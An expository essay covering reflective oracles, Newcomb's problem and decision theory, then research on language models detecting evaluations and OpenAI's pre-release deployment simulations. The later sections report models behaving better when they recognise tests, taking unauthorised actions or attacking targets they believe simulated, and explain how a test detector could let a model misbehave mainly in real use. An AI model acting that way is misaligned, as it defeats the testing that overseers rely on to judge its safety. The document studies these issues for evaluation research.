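The same reasoning works for two programs that play matching pennies by consulting the oracle about each other. The matcher plays heads if the oracle answers that its opponent plays heads more than half the time, and tails otherwise. The mismatcher makes the same query about the matcher and does the opposite. If the mismatcher played heads more than half the time, the matcher would always play heads, so the mismatcher would always play tails, which is a contradiction. If the mismatcher played heads less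 than half the time, the matcher would always play tails, so the mismatcher would always play heads, another contradiction. A similar argument applies to the matcher, so both must play heads exactly half the time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium.

The right probability of heads can differ from one half. Suppose the mismatcher pays £3 if both coins show heads, but only £1 if both show tails. The matcher then does better with heads, and the mismatcher with tails, whenever its opponent plays heads more than a quarter of the time. If each program asks the oracle about a probability of a quarter instead of a half, both end up playing heads exactly a quarter of the time. Each plays heads just often enough that the other does equally well with either option, so the right probability for one player depends on the other's payoffs.

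Fallenstein and colleagues prove that programs which use a reflective oracle to choose their best option play a Nash equilibrium in every finite game, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. If a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the programs play. Similarly, if three different forecasts of a bank run would each be self-fulfilling, the predictor's choice of forecast determines which one comes true.

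A reflective oracle doesn't solve the halting problem. If a program runs forever, the third rule allows any answer about it, so the answer doesn't reveal whether the program halts. No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) show in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a program can approach one by producing a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right probabilities, but there is no general way to tell when they have settled.

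The "grain of truth" in that title is a condition for learning to predict other players. A player who starts with a range of hypotheses about his opponents' strategies, and updates their probabilities from experience, will learn to predict his opponents if he initially gave their actual strategies some positive probability. This condition is hard to meet when the opponents learn in the same way. For example, a player who considers every strategy that a program could follow may need a strategy that no program could follow, so his hypotheses don't include an opponent like himself. Leike and colleagues avoid this problem by letting strategies consult a reflective oracle. The resulting set of strategies contains all the computable ones and the best responses to beliefs about that set.

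Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) extend this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They prove that players with such beliefs converge towards equilibrium in known repeated games, and apply the theory to players that predict their own actions instead of planning them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans and colleagues, 2025) also studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and finds that idealised agents of this kind can form consistent predictions of one another.

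### Rational players who never learn to predict each other

Foster and Young (2001) reached a less encouraging result in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*. Two players repeatedly play matching pennies, with a small random amount added to each payoff before the first round. Each player knows their own payoffs but not the other's. Each uses any learning method to predict what the other will do, then chooses the best response to that prediction.

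The argument is easiest to follow if the players care only about the current round and base their predictions on past play:

1. A player has a reason to mix heads and tails only if his prediction makes them exactly equally good for him. This requires the prediction to equal one particular number, which depends on his own payoffs.
2. Since the payoffs vary continuously, the chance that a prediction ever hits that number exactly is zero. Each player therefore makes a definite choice every round.
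3. If both had learned to predict well, each would be nearly certain of the other's choice, and right about it.
4. The player who wants to match would then match, and the player who wants to differ would differ. Both can't happen in the same round.

At least one player must therefore keep making predictions that are substantially wrong some fraction of the time. Foster and Young explain this as a feedback loop. When a player acts on a prediction, his opponent can observe the action and may respond by changing the behaviour the player was trying to predict.

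Neither player can avoid the problem by tossing a coin, because a perfectly rational player has no reason to do so when one option looks even slightly better. He would also need to know his opponent's payoffs to keep the opponent indifferent between the options. A reflective oracle avoids this difficulty because its answers depend on both programs, including their payoffs.

Leike and colleagues' positive result assumes that each player gives positive probability to the opponent's actual strategy, so it doesn't contradict Foster and Young's. A player can give positive probability to every program, because there are only as many programs as whole numbers, but not to every payoff in a continuous range. A payoff drawn at random from such a range is almost certainly a number that no program can compute.

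Foster and Young's impossibility result also depends on the players being perfectly rational. Their *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003) considers players who accept options very slightly worse than the best and who replace their theory of the opponent when recent play contradicts it. Such players are close to equilibrium most of the time, and they learn to predict each other's probabilities. In ordinary matching pennies those probabilities are close to one half, so neither player gets much better at guessing the next move.

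## Newcomb's predictor and an agent that can simulate it

In Newcomb's problem, a player can win a million dollars because a predictor correctly foresaw her choice, whereas in matching pennies she loses whenever the machine predicts her move. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

A predictor with an excellent record has put $1,000 in a transparent box. It has put $1 million in a second, opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. She can now take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

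| | The predictor expected one box | The predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for two-boxing is that the million is either already there or not, and in both cases the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers usually end up with more money. If the predictor is correct for 90% of each group, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. One-boxers do better on average as long as the predictor is correct more than 50.05% of the time.

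Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, trace the conflict to different assumptions about how the choice and the prediction are related. Someone who compares average payoffs holds the predictor's accuracy fixed, so a different choice goes with a different prediction. Someone who argues for two-boxing holds the prediction fixed, so the choice determines whether the predictor is right.

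Choosing at random protects a player in matching pennies, but it does not help the agent here. Suppose she one-boxes with probability *p*, and the predictor knows *p* and fills the opaque box with the same probability. Her average winnings are then 1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*) dollars. She averages $500,500 if she tosses a fair coin, and does best if she always one-boxes (*p* = 1).

### When the player can see the million

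The computer scientist Gary Drescher discussed a version with two transparent boxes in his 2006 book *Good and Real*. The player can now see what the predictor expects before she chooses, so this is a revealed prediction. She can respond in four ways:

| If she sees the million | If she sees an empty box | Predictions that would come true |
|---|---|---|
| takes one box | takes one box | "one box" |
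| takes both | takes both | "both" |
| takes one box | takes both | either |
| takes both | takes one box | neither |

The player in the last row is a contrary subject. She takes both boxes if the predictor puts in the million, and only the empty box if it doesn't. Few people would give up $1,000 to spite a predictor, but if one of them plays, either prediction will be wrong. Assuming that the predictor is always right therefore also means assuming that no such player takes part, so its perfect record would depend partly on who plays.

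Drescher avoids the problem by having the predictor simulate how the player would react to seeing the million. The predictor puts the million in the box only if the simulated player takes one box. The contrary player takes both in the simulation, so in reality she finds an empty box, takes only that box, and leaves with nothing. The predictor has made no mistake, because it predicted only what she would do if she saw the million. Under these rules, the players in the first and third rows get $1 million and the player in the second gets $1,000, so the contrary player does worst of the four.

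*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* suggests that a player who sees the million should consider whether she is inside the predictor's simulation. If she is, her choice determines whether the real player will find a million dollars. This possibility gives even a player who cares only about the effects of her choice a good reason to take one box, since she risks $1,000 for a fair chance of securing a million. But the reason disappears if the predictor uses a cruder method, such as a personality test, because the player then knows she is real.

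### An agent that works out the prediction

Even if the second box is opaque, a player with enough computing power might learn what is in it by simulating the predictor. Drescher proposed this case in April 2010 and said he had distilled it from similar cases that Wei Dai and others had discussed. Vladimir Slepnev posted it on the online forum LessWrong in 2011 as *Example decision theory problem*. It became known as "agent simulates predictor", where "agent" means whoever makes the choice.

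The agent is a program that follows updateless decision theory, which Dai proposed in 2009. For each policy it might adopt, it asks how things would turn out if its program followed that policy, and it adopts the best one. This normally leads to one-boxing, because the prediction depends on what the program does. In Drescher's case it goes wrong:

1. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail, but it knows how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power it has.
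2. The agent can simulate the predictor completely, so it works out the prediction.
3. The agent now treats the prediction as a fact that would be the same whatever it chose. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so it two-boxes.
4. The predictor can follow this reasoning without running the simulation. It concludes that the agent will two-box, and leaves the opaque box empty.
5. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

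This agent loses the million because it can finish its calculation, whereas Scriven's smuggler could escape only if he finished his in time. The weaker predictor succeeds because it only has to establish that the agent will two-box whichever answer the calculation gives, and it can do that without reproducing the calculation. The agent is therefore not contrary, and "both" is the only fixed point.

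Computing power can also be a handicap in bargaining. Suppose two players each write down how much of $10 they want, and both get nothing if the total is more than $10. If one player knows that his opponent is a machine that will simulate him, he can write $9. The machine predicts this, and its best response is to write $1.

Some readers of Slepnev's post thought the problem was unfair. One argued that a predictor should respond only to what the agent does in each situation, not to how it decides, because otherwise anybody could invent a problem that only one favoured method can win. This rule seems reasonable, but Drescher's case may not break it. An agent that one-boxed regardless of what it found out would get the million, however it reached that policy.

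Another reader objected that the post didn't specify what the predictor does if it reaches no conclusion. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) specifies that the predictor leaves the box empty in that case. The agent and the predictor both search for proofs. One can search without limit but uses only the standard axioms of arithmetic. The other can search only for proofs up to a certain length, but uses the stronger axioms of set theory, which imply that the axioms of arithmetic never lead to a false conclusion.

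| Unlimited search, weaker axioms | Limited search, stronger axioms | What the agent does | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Agent | takes one box | $1,000,000 |
| Agent | Predictor | takes both boxes | $1,000 |

When the predictor has the unlimited search, the agent can't follow that search to the end. But it can quickly prove that the predictor will find a proof of one-boxing if and only if the agent one-boxes. It concludes that one-boxing pays a million, so it one-boxes.

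An agent with the unlimited search can work out whether the box is full. The agent then proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000 if the box is full or $1,000 if it is empty. It two-boxes in both cases, and the predictor can prove this with a short argument. A commenter on the post notes that this agent has no proof that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so two-boxing may be a sensible response to what it knows.

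### Knowing less, or acting as if one did

The agent could avoid the problem by not simulating the predictor, or by ignoring the result. A person could decide not to look, but it is harder to write a general decision procedure that does this when it should. The formal versions of updateless decision theory at the time had no way to represent a decision to stop thinking.

Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, proposed using a diagonal argument to prevent the agent from inferring, within a set number of steps, that the predictor expects one-boxing. The agent should still be able to infer that the predictor expects one-boxing *if* the agent one-boxes, and it needs only this conditional to see that one-boxing pays.

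Abram Demski suggested a different approach in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). His agent uses a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent chooses a policy early, before the program has worked out the prediction, so it can still regard the prediction as depending on its policy. It then keeps to that policy after learning more. But if it chooses too early, its probabilities are chaotic, and if it waits too long, it already knows the prediction. Demski offered no principled way to pick the moment, and admitted that the approach might be "just a dirty trick".

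### Is it rational to leave the $1,000?

In these cases, an agent that can exploit a prediction ends up poorer than one that reliably won't. The predictor is right about both agents, so being predictable isn't enough to get the million. The predictor must foresee that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind even when the agent knows the million is there. In other situations predictability is a disadvantage, as when a smuggler loses his cargo because an officer foresees his route, or other drivers push in front of a motorist who always gives way.

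Many philosophers accept that one-boxers end up richer but deny that one-boxing is rational. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that when the boxes are transparent, it is rational to take both, because this guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. He grants that almost everyone who irrationally takes one box will leave with $1 million. He is replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it turns out for the agent.

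In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz appeals to the principle that you should do as well as you can in your present situation. A player who sees the million is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while one who sees an empty box is choosing between nothing and $1,000. Neither can choose between $1,000,000 and $1,000. On this view, two-boxers are poorer because the predictor gave them worse options, even though they chose the better of the two they had.

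The two-boxer in the dialogue *Why one-box?* agrees that rationality is about winning. The dispute is over which winnings to credit to the decision. A two-boxer can attribute the $1 million to the kind of person the predictor took the player to be, and only the $1,000 to the player's choice.

One-boxers and two-boxers can agree on what to do before the prediction. A player who signs a contract to pay $2,000 if she two-boxes will one-box, and if the predictor knows about the contract, she will get the million. Two-boxers can recommend signing because it affects what the predictor puts in the box. They can also advise a programmer to write a one-boxing program if a predictor will examine it later.

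They still disagree about a player who had no such opportunity. Drescher points out that the predictor might have examined the world before the player was born. He also argues that cultivating a disposition to one-box isn't enough unless it removes the later choice, because otherwise she will still need a reason to leave the $1,000 when she chooses. Drescher thinks she has such a reason, while Schwarz's principle implies that she doesn't. The results of the game can't settle this, since both sides agree on what each player receives.

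### A rule against proving one's own choice

An agent can also do badly by proving too much about its own choice, even if nobody is trying to predict it. Slepnev's version of updateless decision theory represents the agent as a program *A* inside a larger program *U*, which computes the payoff. *A* has the text of both programs, and for each action *a* it looks for a proof, in some formal system *S*, that if *A* does *a*, then *U* returns some payoff *u*. It then takes the action with the highest proven payoff.

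*A* is deterministic, so it will take one particular action, and taking any other is logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue that a theory of good decisions must still specify what would follow from the impossible actions. Ordinary logic is poorly suited to this because it counts every "if" statement with a false condition as true, including "If 7 is even, the moon is made of cheese."

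*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how this can mislead an agent choosing between $5 and $10. The argument uses Löb's theorem: if *S* can prove that a statement is true whenever it is provable in *S*, then *S* can prove the statement.

1. Suppose *S* proves that the agent takes the $5.
2. *S* then also proves that the agent doesn't take the $10. It follows, by the logic of false conditions, that "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing".
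3. If the agent finds this proof before any other about the $10, it compares $5 with nothing and takes the $5.
4. *S* can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so it proves "if it is provable that the agent takes the $5, the agent takes the $5".
5. By Löb's theorem, *S* proves that the agent takes the $5, and the agent does so.

The agent gives up $5 by relying on a statement that is true only because the agent never takes the $10. This doesn't happen to every such agent, because step 4 works only if *S* can prove enough about the order in which the agent finds proofs.

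Nesov's solution was a rule that the agent applies before comparing payoffs. If *S* proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent takes it immediately. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, calls this playing "chicken with the universe". If *S* proved that the agent would not take the $10, the agent would take it, and *S* would have proved a falsehood. So if *S* proves only truths, it never proves that the agent will reject an option, and the agent never has to act on the rule.

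Slepnev applies the rule to Newcomb's problem. *S* can prove from the text of *U* that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. If *S* could also prove that one-boxing pays $42, the two payoffs for one-boxing would contradict each other, so *S* would prove that the agent doesn't one-box. The rule would then make the agent one-box, and *S* would have proved a falsehood. Therefore, if *S* proves only truths, the agent finds only the two correct payoffs and one-boxes.

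The rule makes the agent act against any proof in *S* about its own choice, as Turing-style programs act against their checkers' predictions. But the rule is meant to let the agent compare its options sensibly, and it doesn't prevent others from predicting the agent. Slepnev's argument is a correct prediction that the agent will one-box. It relies on the assumption that *S* proves only truths, which *S* cannot prove about itself. A predictor that makes this assumption can foresee the choice and fill the box.

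Slepnev's version of the rule requires an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists, so no ordinary program could follow it. Benson-Tilsen also finds it unsatisfying that the agent sabotages its knowledge of itself, and thinks it unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own program. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities. The natural equivalent is to immediately take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework this might only raise the probability to an infinitesimal.

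Even so, he proves that a simple class of agents, which know the order in which they search for proofs, need something like Nesov's rule. They can be sure of choosing the best action only if, for each action, they look first for a proof that it yields the highest possible payoff. This has the same effect as the rule because if *S* proved that the agent would not take some action, it would also prove that the action yields the highest payoff, and the agent would take it.

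The rule stops the agent from proving what it will do, but it does not solve Drescher's problem, because an agent that can simulate the predictor can still find out what is in the box. A participant in the discussion of Slepnev's post listed "agent simulates predictor" among the cases for which they had "no good story".

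## Language models that can tell when they are being tested

In Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor simulates the player to determine how she would react to seeing $1,000,000. A player who could tell the simulation from the real game could take one box in the simulation and both in reality. She would leave with $1,001,000 without needing to know what the predictor had predicted.

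Companies that test a language model before release have a similar problem. They use how often it misbehaves in tests to predict how often it will misbehave in real use. This prediction can fail if the model behaves differently when its situation looks like a test. The model never receives the prediction and doesn't have to compute it, so it need not be a contrary subject. Similarly, a restaurant that cleans its kitchen whenever someone who looks like an inspector arrives will get good hygiene ratings that are a poor guide to the kitchen on other days, even if the cook has no idea what rating the inspector expects.

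Researchers separately measure whether a model can tell tests from real use, whether it mentions the possibility of a test unprompted, and whether its behaviour changes as a result. There is good evidence that many models can tell the difference, but the evidence on whether their behaviour changes is more mixed.

### Sorting tests from real conversations

Suppose a model rates many transcripts by how much each looks like a test. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript above a randomly chosen real one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Only the order of the ratings matters, so rating every transcript too high by the same amount doesn't lower the score.

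*Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) was the first large measurement of this ability. According to Li and colleagues, the study collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and tried nine leading models. The best overall score was 0.83, and scores reached 0.95 on transcripts where a model uses software tools to carry out a task. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that even the best model did worse than people.

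Li and colleagues' own benchmark, EvalDetectBench, has 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They ask each model up to five questions about each transcript, and the model's rating of the transcript is the share of its answers that point to a test. Of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.89, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, at 0.76. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones, so later models may well do better.

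Smaller models are worse at telling when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models that anyone can download, using 500 chats in the style of Needham and colleagues' collection. Of the 37, 24 did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size raised it by about 0.07.

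### What the models notice

A model might recognise a test by working out its purpose or just by noticing multiple-choice options. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to explain their answers and used another model to classify the explanations. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned the format or artificial-looking details such as mock websites. In models with around 12 billion, this fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved remembering a known benchmark or inferring what the question was for. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that a model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer.

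Nayan and colleagues separated the effect of a prompt's format from that of its purpose, using 5,733 prompts that included real requests written like benchmark questions and test questions written casually. The best score fell to 0.622. One version of Llama 3.1 dropped from 0.644 to 0.491, no better than guessing. It correctly classified more than 90% of the tests in benchmark format but almost none of the real requests in that format.

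A model that recognizes tests by their format alone can make test results misleading, though it may be generous to call this awareness. If a company's tests look like exam papers and its customers' requests don't, the model can use the format to tell them apart. The company can try rewriting the tests to look less like exams. Singh and Chaudhary rewrote 200 prompts that models had confidently classified as tests, and the models changed their classification 48% of the time on average. This rose to about 71% when the researchers also adjusted the models' internal activity. They measured only how the models classified the prompts, not how the models behaved.

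A model may also react to the style of the model that wrote the transcript. Li and colleagues had six models judge coding sessions involving each of the six. Every session was real, so "test" was always the wrong answer. Sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged a rating of 0.41, compared with 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini models. Which model wrote the session explained 11.25% of the variation in ratings, when it should have explained none. If a benchmark takes its real conversations mostly from one model and its tests from another, a judge can sort them partly by style and appear better at recognizing tests than it is.

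Li and colleagues replaced the ends of the conversations with text written by the judging model, but the differences remained even when they replaced the last nine messages. They recommend using real conversations with the model under test or a closely related one. Few or no such conversations exist for an unreleased model, so they also offer a statistical correction.

### The effect of asking

These experiments all ask the model about testing, a subject it might never have considered otherwise. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. This seems reasonable only if the model answers honestly and the questions reveal its full ability. Nobody has checked whether the answers are honest, and a model that hid its ability would score low.

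The wording of the question also makes a large difference. GPT-5.4 almost never classed one set of coding tests as tests when Li and colleagues asked about the motive behind the interaction, but it did so at least 89% of the time when they asked where the same transcripts came from. Needham and colleagues chose five questions that suited GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set like this could lower a model's score by up to 0.08, so they chose the questions separately for each model.

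Asking a model whether it is being tested can also make it suspicious. This doesn't affect the AUROC if it raises all the ratings equally, but it does if it raises them more for ambiguous real conversations than for obvious tests. Examining the model's internal activity doesn't require asking the model anything, but outside researchers can't do this with models whose owners keep the internals private.

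### Models that don't mention it

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can search it for remarks about being tested. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, includes later results from Apollo, in which Astra voiced awareness in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. The rate depends heavily on the situation. It was 9.6% on simulated versions of coding tasks from OpenAI's staff and 0.76% in the original sessions, which involved several models.

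A model that never mentions testing may still have recognised the test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six downloadable models wrote with what went on inside them:

1. They took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study by Hua and colleagues. The prompts in each pair matched except that one suggested a real user and the other an evaluator.
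2. They recorded each model's internal activity on both prompts, and averaged the differences to get a direction from "test" to "real use".
3. They measured where new prompts fell along this direction. The new prompts were 100 real requests and 100 from MASK, a benchmark for honesty.
4. Separately, each model answered 1,000 MASK prompts three times, and GPT-5.4 rated the answers for signs that the model knew it was in a test.

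The internal measure had an AUROC above 0.7 for every model, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness of being tested. Prompts that scored higher on the internal measure were hardly more likely to make the model mention testing. The correlation between the two measures stayed below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was weaker than the strongest correlation that random directions produced.

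The figure of 0.7 somewhat overstates the result. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and Heidari and colleagues report the score from the best layer for each model, though some layers scored below chance. MASK prompts also differ from real requests in topic, style and length. The matched pairs make it less likely that the internal measure picks up these differences, but don't rule it out. The experiment still clearly shows that counting remarks and examining internals can give very different results.

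Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports something similar in a much larger model. Researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. They applied it to a long simulated conversation with a user who had become dependent on the model. Nobody mentioned grading, but the tool's output described the conversation at several points as a graded exercise, once as a "reward-model scoring example". These sentences could be wrong, since a model generates them. The researchers also looked mainly at transcripts that had already raised concern, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

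Counts of a model's remarks about being tested may become less useful as training continues. OpenAI calls reasoning about grading or oversight "metagaming", and warns that it may not stay visible in a model's written reasoning. A falling count could mean that the model recognises fewer tests, or that it has stopped writing about them.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

Developers have reported that a model sometimes appears to behave differently when it recognises a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model would "generally behave unusually well" after recognising one. Anthropic later withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often recognised the scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025). Apollo thought that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about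 its alignment, partly because the model recognised so many tests.

A model that recognises a test may also behave worse. Anthropic's tool suggested that Mythos 5.1 sometimes took an unauthorised action while treating its surroundings as fake. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked outside targets in simulated hacking exercises, and that it often considered whether the targets were simulated. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake, the exercises exaggerate the danger. But the institute notes that in real security incidents, other companies' models have wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated. A model that attacks whatever it believes is fake could therefore attack a real target by mistake.

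It is harder to show that recognition causes the change. Apollo found that GPT-5 misbehaved covertly less often in samples where it mentioned an alignment test, but this was due to differences between the test scenarios. For example, suppose a model goes through an obvious test and a subtle test 100 times each:

| | Runs that mention testing | Misbehaviour when it mentions testing | Misbehaviour when it doesn't |
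|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious test | 80 | 5% | 5% |
| Subtle test | 20 | 25% | 25% |
| Both together | 100 | 9% | 21% |

Mentioning the test makes no difference to how often the model misbehaves in either scenario. A difference appears in the combined figures only because most of the mentions come from the scenario in which the model rarely misbehaves anyway.

Researchers can avoid this problem by changing only the description of a request. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied 18.0% of the time with the original requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Since both introductions reduced compliance, perhaps any reminder that the answer matters makes the models more careful, whether or not it mentions a grader.

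Nayan and colleagues also gave one small model 2,587 pairs of matching prompts, one presented as real and the other as hypothetical. It refused outright 16.5% of the time when the prompt was presented as real and 10.7% when it was presented as hypothetical. It complied about equally often in both cases, and ambiguous answers made up almost all of the difference in refusals. Because the model is told what kind of situation it is in, these experiments don't show what it would do if it had to work this out for itself.

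Experiments that edit a model's reasoning give more direct evidence. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites some in which removing remarks about testing could increase the model's covert misbehaviour. But other studies found weaker effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that Sheshadri and colleagues measured the "compliance gap", the difference in how often a model goes along with requests depending on whether it thinks it is being observed. The gap exceeded 1% in only five of 25 models. Knecht and colleagues found that voiced awareness of being tested had a limited effect on behaviour. Recognising a test probably changes what some models do in some tests, but nobody can yet infer the size or even the direction of the change from a detection score.

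### How far tests and use can differ

A simple inequality limits how far a model's behaviour in tests can differ from its behaviour in use. Let *T*(*x*) be the probability that a test gives the model input *x*, and *U*(*x*) the probability that real use does. The input includes everything the model sees before it acts. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model misbehaves on input *x*. Its rate of misbehaviour is the sum of *T*(*x*)*m*(*x*) over all inputs in tests, and the sum of *U*(*x*)*m*(*x*) in use. The rate in use minus the rate in tests is therefore

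Σ *m*(*x*)[*U*(*x*) − *T*(*x*)].

This is as large as possible when the model always misbehaves on inputs that are more common in use than in tests, and never on any others. The sum is then the total of *U*(*x*) − *T*(*x*) over the inputs that are more common in use. Mathematicians call this total the statistical distance, or total variation distance, between the two sets of inputs. It is 0 if every input is equally common in both, and 1 if they have no inputs in common. The same limit applies to a model that misbehaves more in tests, because *T* and *U* each add up to 1, so the excess on one side equals the excess on the other. If *d* is the distance, then

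|rate in use − rate in tests| ≤ *d*.

This inequality holds for any policy, meaning any rule that determines how the model responds to each input, regardless of the model's intelligence or motives. If *d* is 0, even a model whose goal is to deceive its testers will misbehave equally often in tests and in use, because it cannot tell them apart. The inequality also covers models with no concept of a test. Such a model may misbehave more in tests because they contain more dangerous requests, so a gap between the two rates is not in itself evidence of awareness.

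Now suppose a model has a detector that flags 90% of tests and wrongly flags 10% of real inputs. The unflagged inputs make up 10% of tests and 90% of use, so *d* must be at least 0.8. The model could use the detector in several ways:

| What the model does | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in use |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves on every unflagged input | 10% | 90% |
| Misbehaves on 1% of unflagged inputs | 0.1% | 0.9% |
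| Misbehaves on every flagged input | 90% | 10% |
| Ignores the detector and misbehaves on 5% of all inputs | 5% | 5% |

A model with the detector could do well in tests and behave much worse in use, but it may not, since the model in the last row has the same detector and behaves the same everywhere. If the model in the second row relied only on the detector, it would still misbehave in about one test in 1,000. A developer who ran 1,000 tests would then have a 63% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once.

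This detector has an AUROC of 0.9, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 0.89. An AUROC of 0.89 doesn't guarantee a detector quite this good, because AUROC averages over every possible cut-off between "test" and "real". If the share of tests flagged exceeds the share of real inputs flagged by at most *J* at every cut-off, the AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − *J*)²/2. An AUROC of 0.89 therefore guarantees a difference of at least 53 percentage points at some cut-off, and an AUROC of 0.76 guarantees at least 31. These figures apply to the benchmark's transcripts, which come from public sources and may not resemble a particular company's traffic.

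A high detection score shows that *d* is at least a certain size, but a low score doesn't show that *d* is small. The model may have hidden what it knew, or a later model may notice a difference that this one missed. To be confident in the test results for every possible model, a developer needs an upper limit on *d*, which detection experiments can't provide.

Even a small *d* gives little reassurance about rare misbehaviour. If *d* is 0.01, a model that never misbehaves in tests could still misbehave in 1% of real conversations, which would be 10,000 of the million conversations it might have in a day.

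## OpenAI's forecasts of model behaviour before release

A company with a model already in use can make its tests closely resemble real use by drawing on records of real conversations. In a method it calls deployment simulation, OpenAI takes conversations that people had with an earlier ChatGPT model, has an unreleased model write the next reply, and counts how often the replies break OpenAI's rules. It uses this count to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release, and can later check the forecast against what happened.

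So far, OpenAI's forecasts have usually been right about whether a behaviour would become more or less common when the change was large. Overall, though, they have been no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change, and one was wrong by a factor of 21.

### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method in five steps:

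1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real service.
3. Have an automatic auditor search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the instructions for a grader, another model that labels each reply, and record how often it finds each kind of misbehaviour. These rates are the forecast.
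5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

Suppose a woman asked GPT-5.2 for the population of a town, then asked it to check a second source. OpenAI keeps the conversation through her second request, including GPT-5.2's first answer, and has GPT-5.4 reply. If GPT-5.4 claims to have checked a website it never opened, the grader labels the reply as lying about tools. The simulation stops after that reply because the woman isn't there to respond. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

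Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. They removed identifying details and used only chats from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out conversations from business accounts, those held through other companies' software and those with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to the rest of ChatGPT's traffic.

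OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment or encouraging a user to depend on the model. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, but also included remarks in the model's reasoning about being tested.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was to use OpenAI's existing set of "challenging prompts", real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. The other was to assume that the new model would misbehave at the same rate as the old one.

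Across three releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). But three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the prompts gave no direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4; the other nine come from releases that Williams and colleagues analysed in retrospect.

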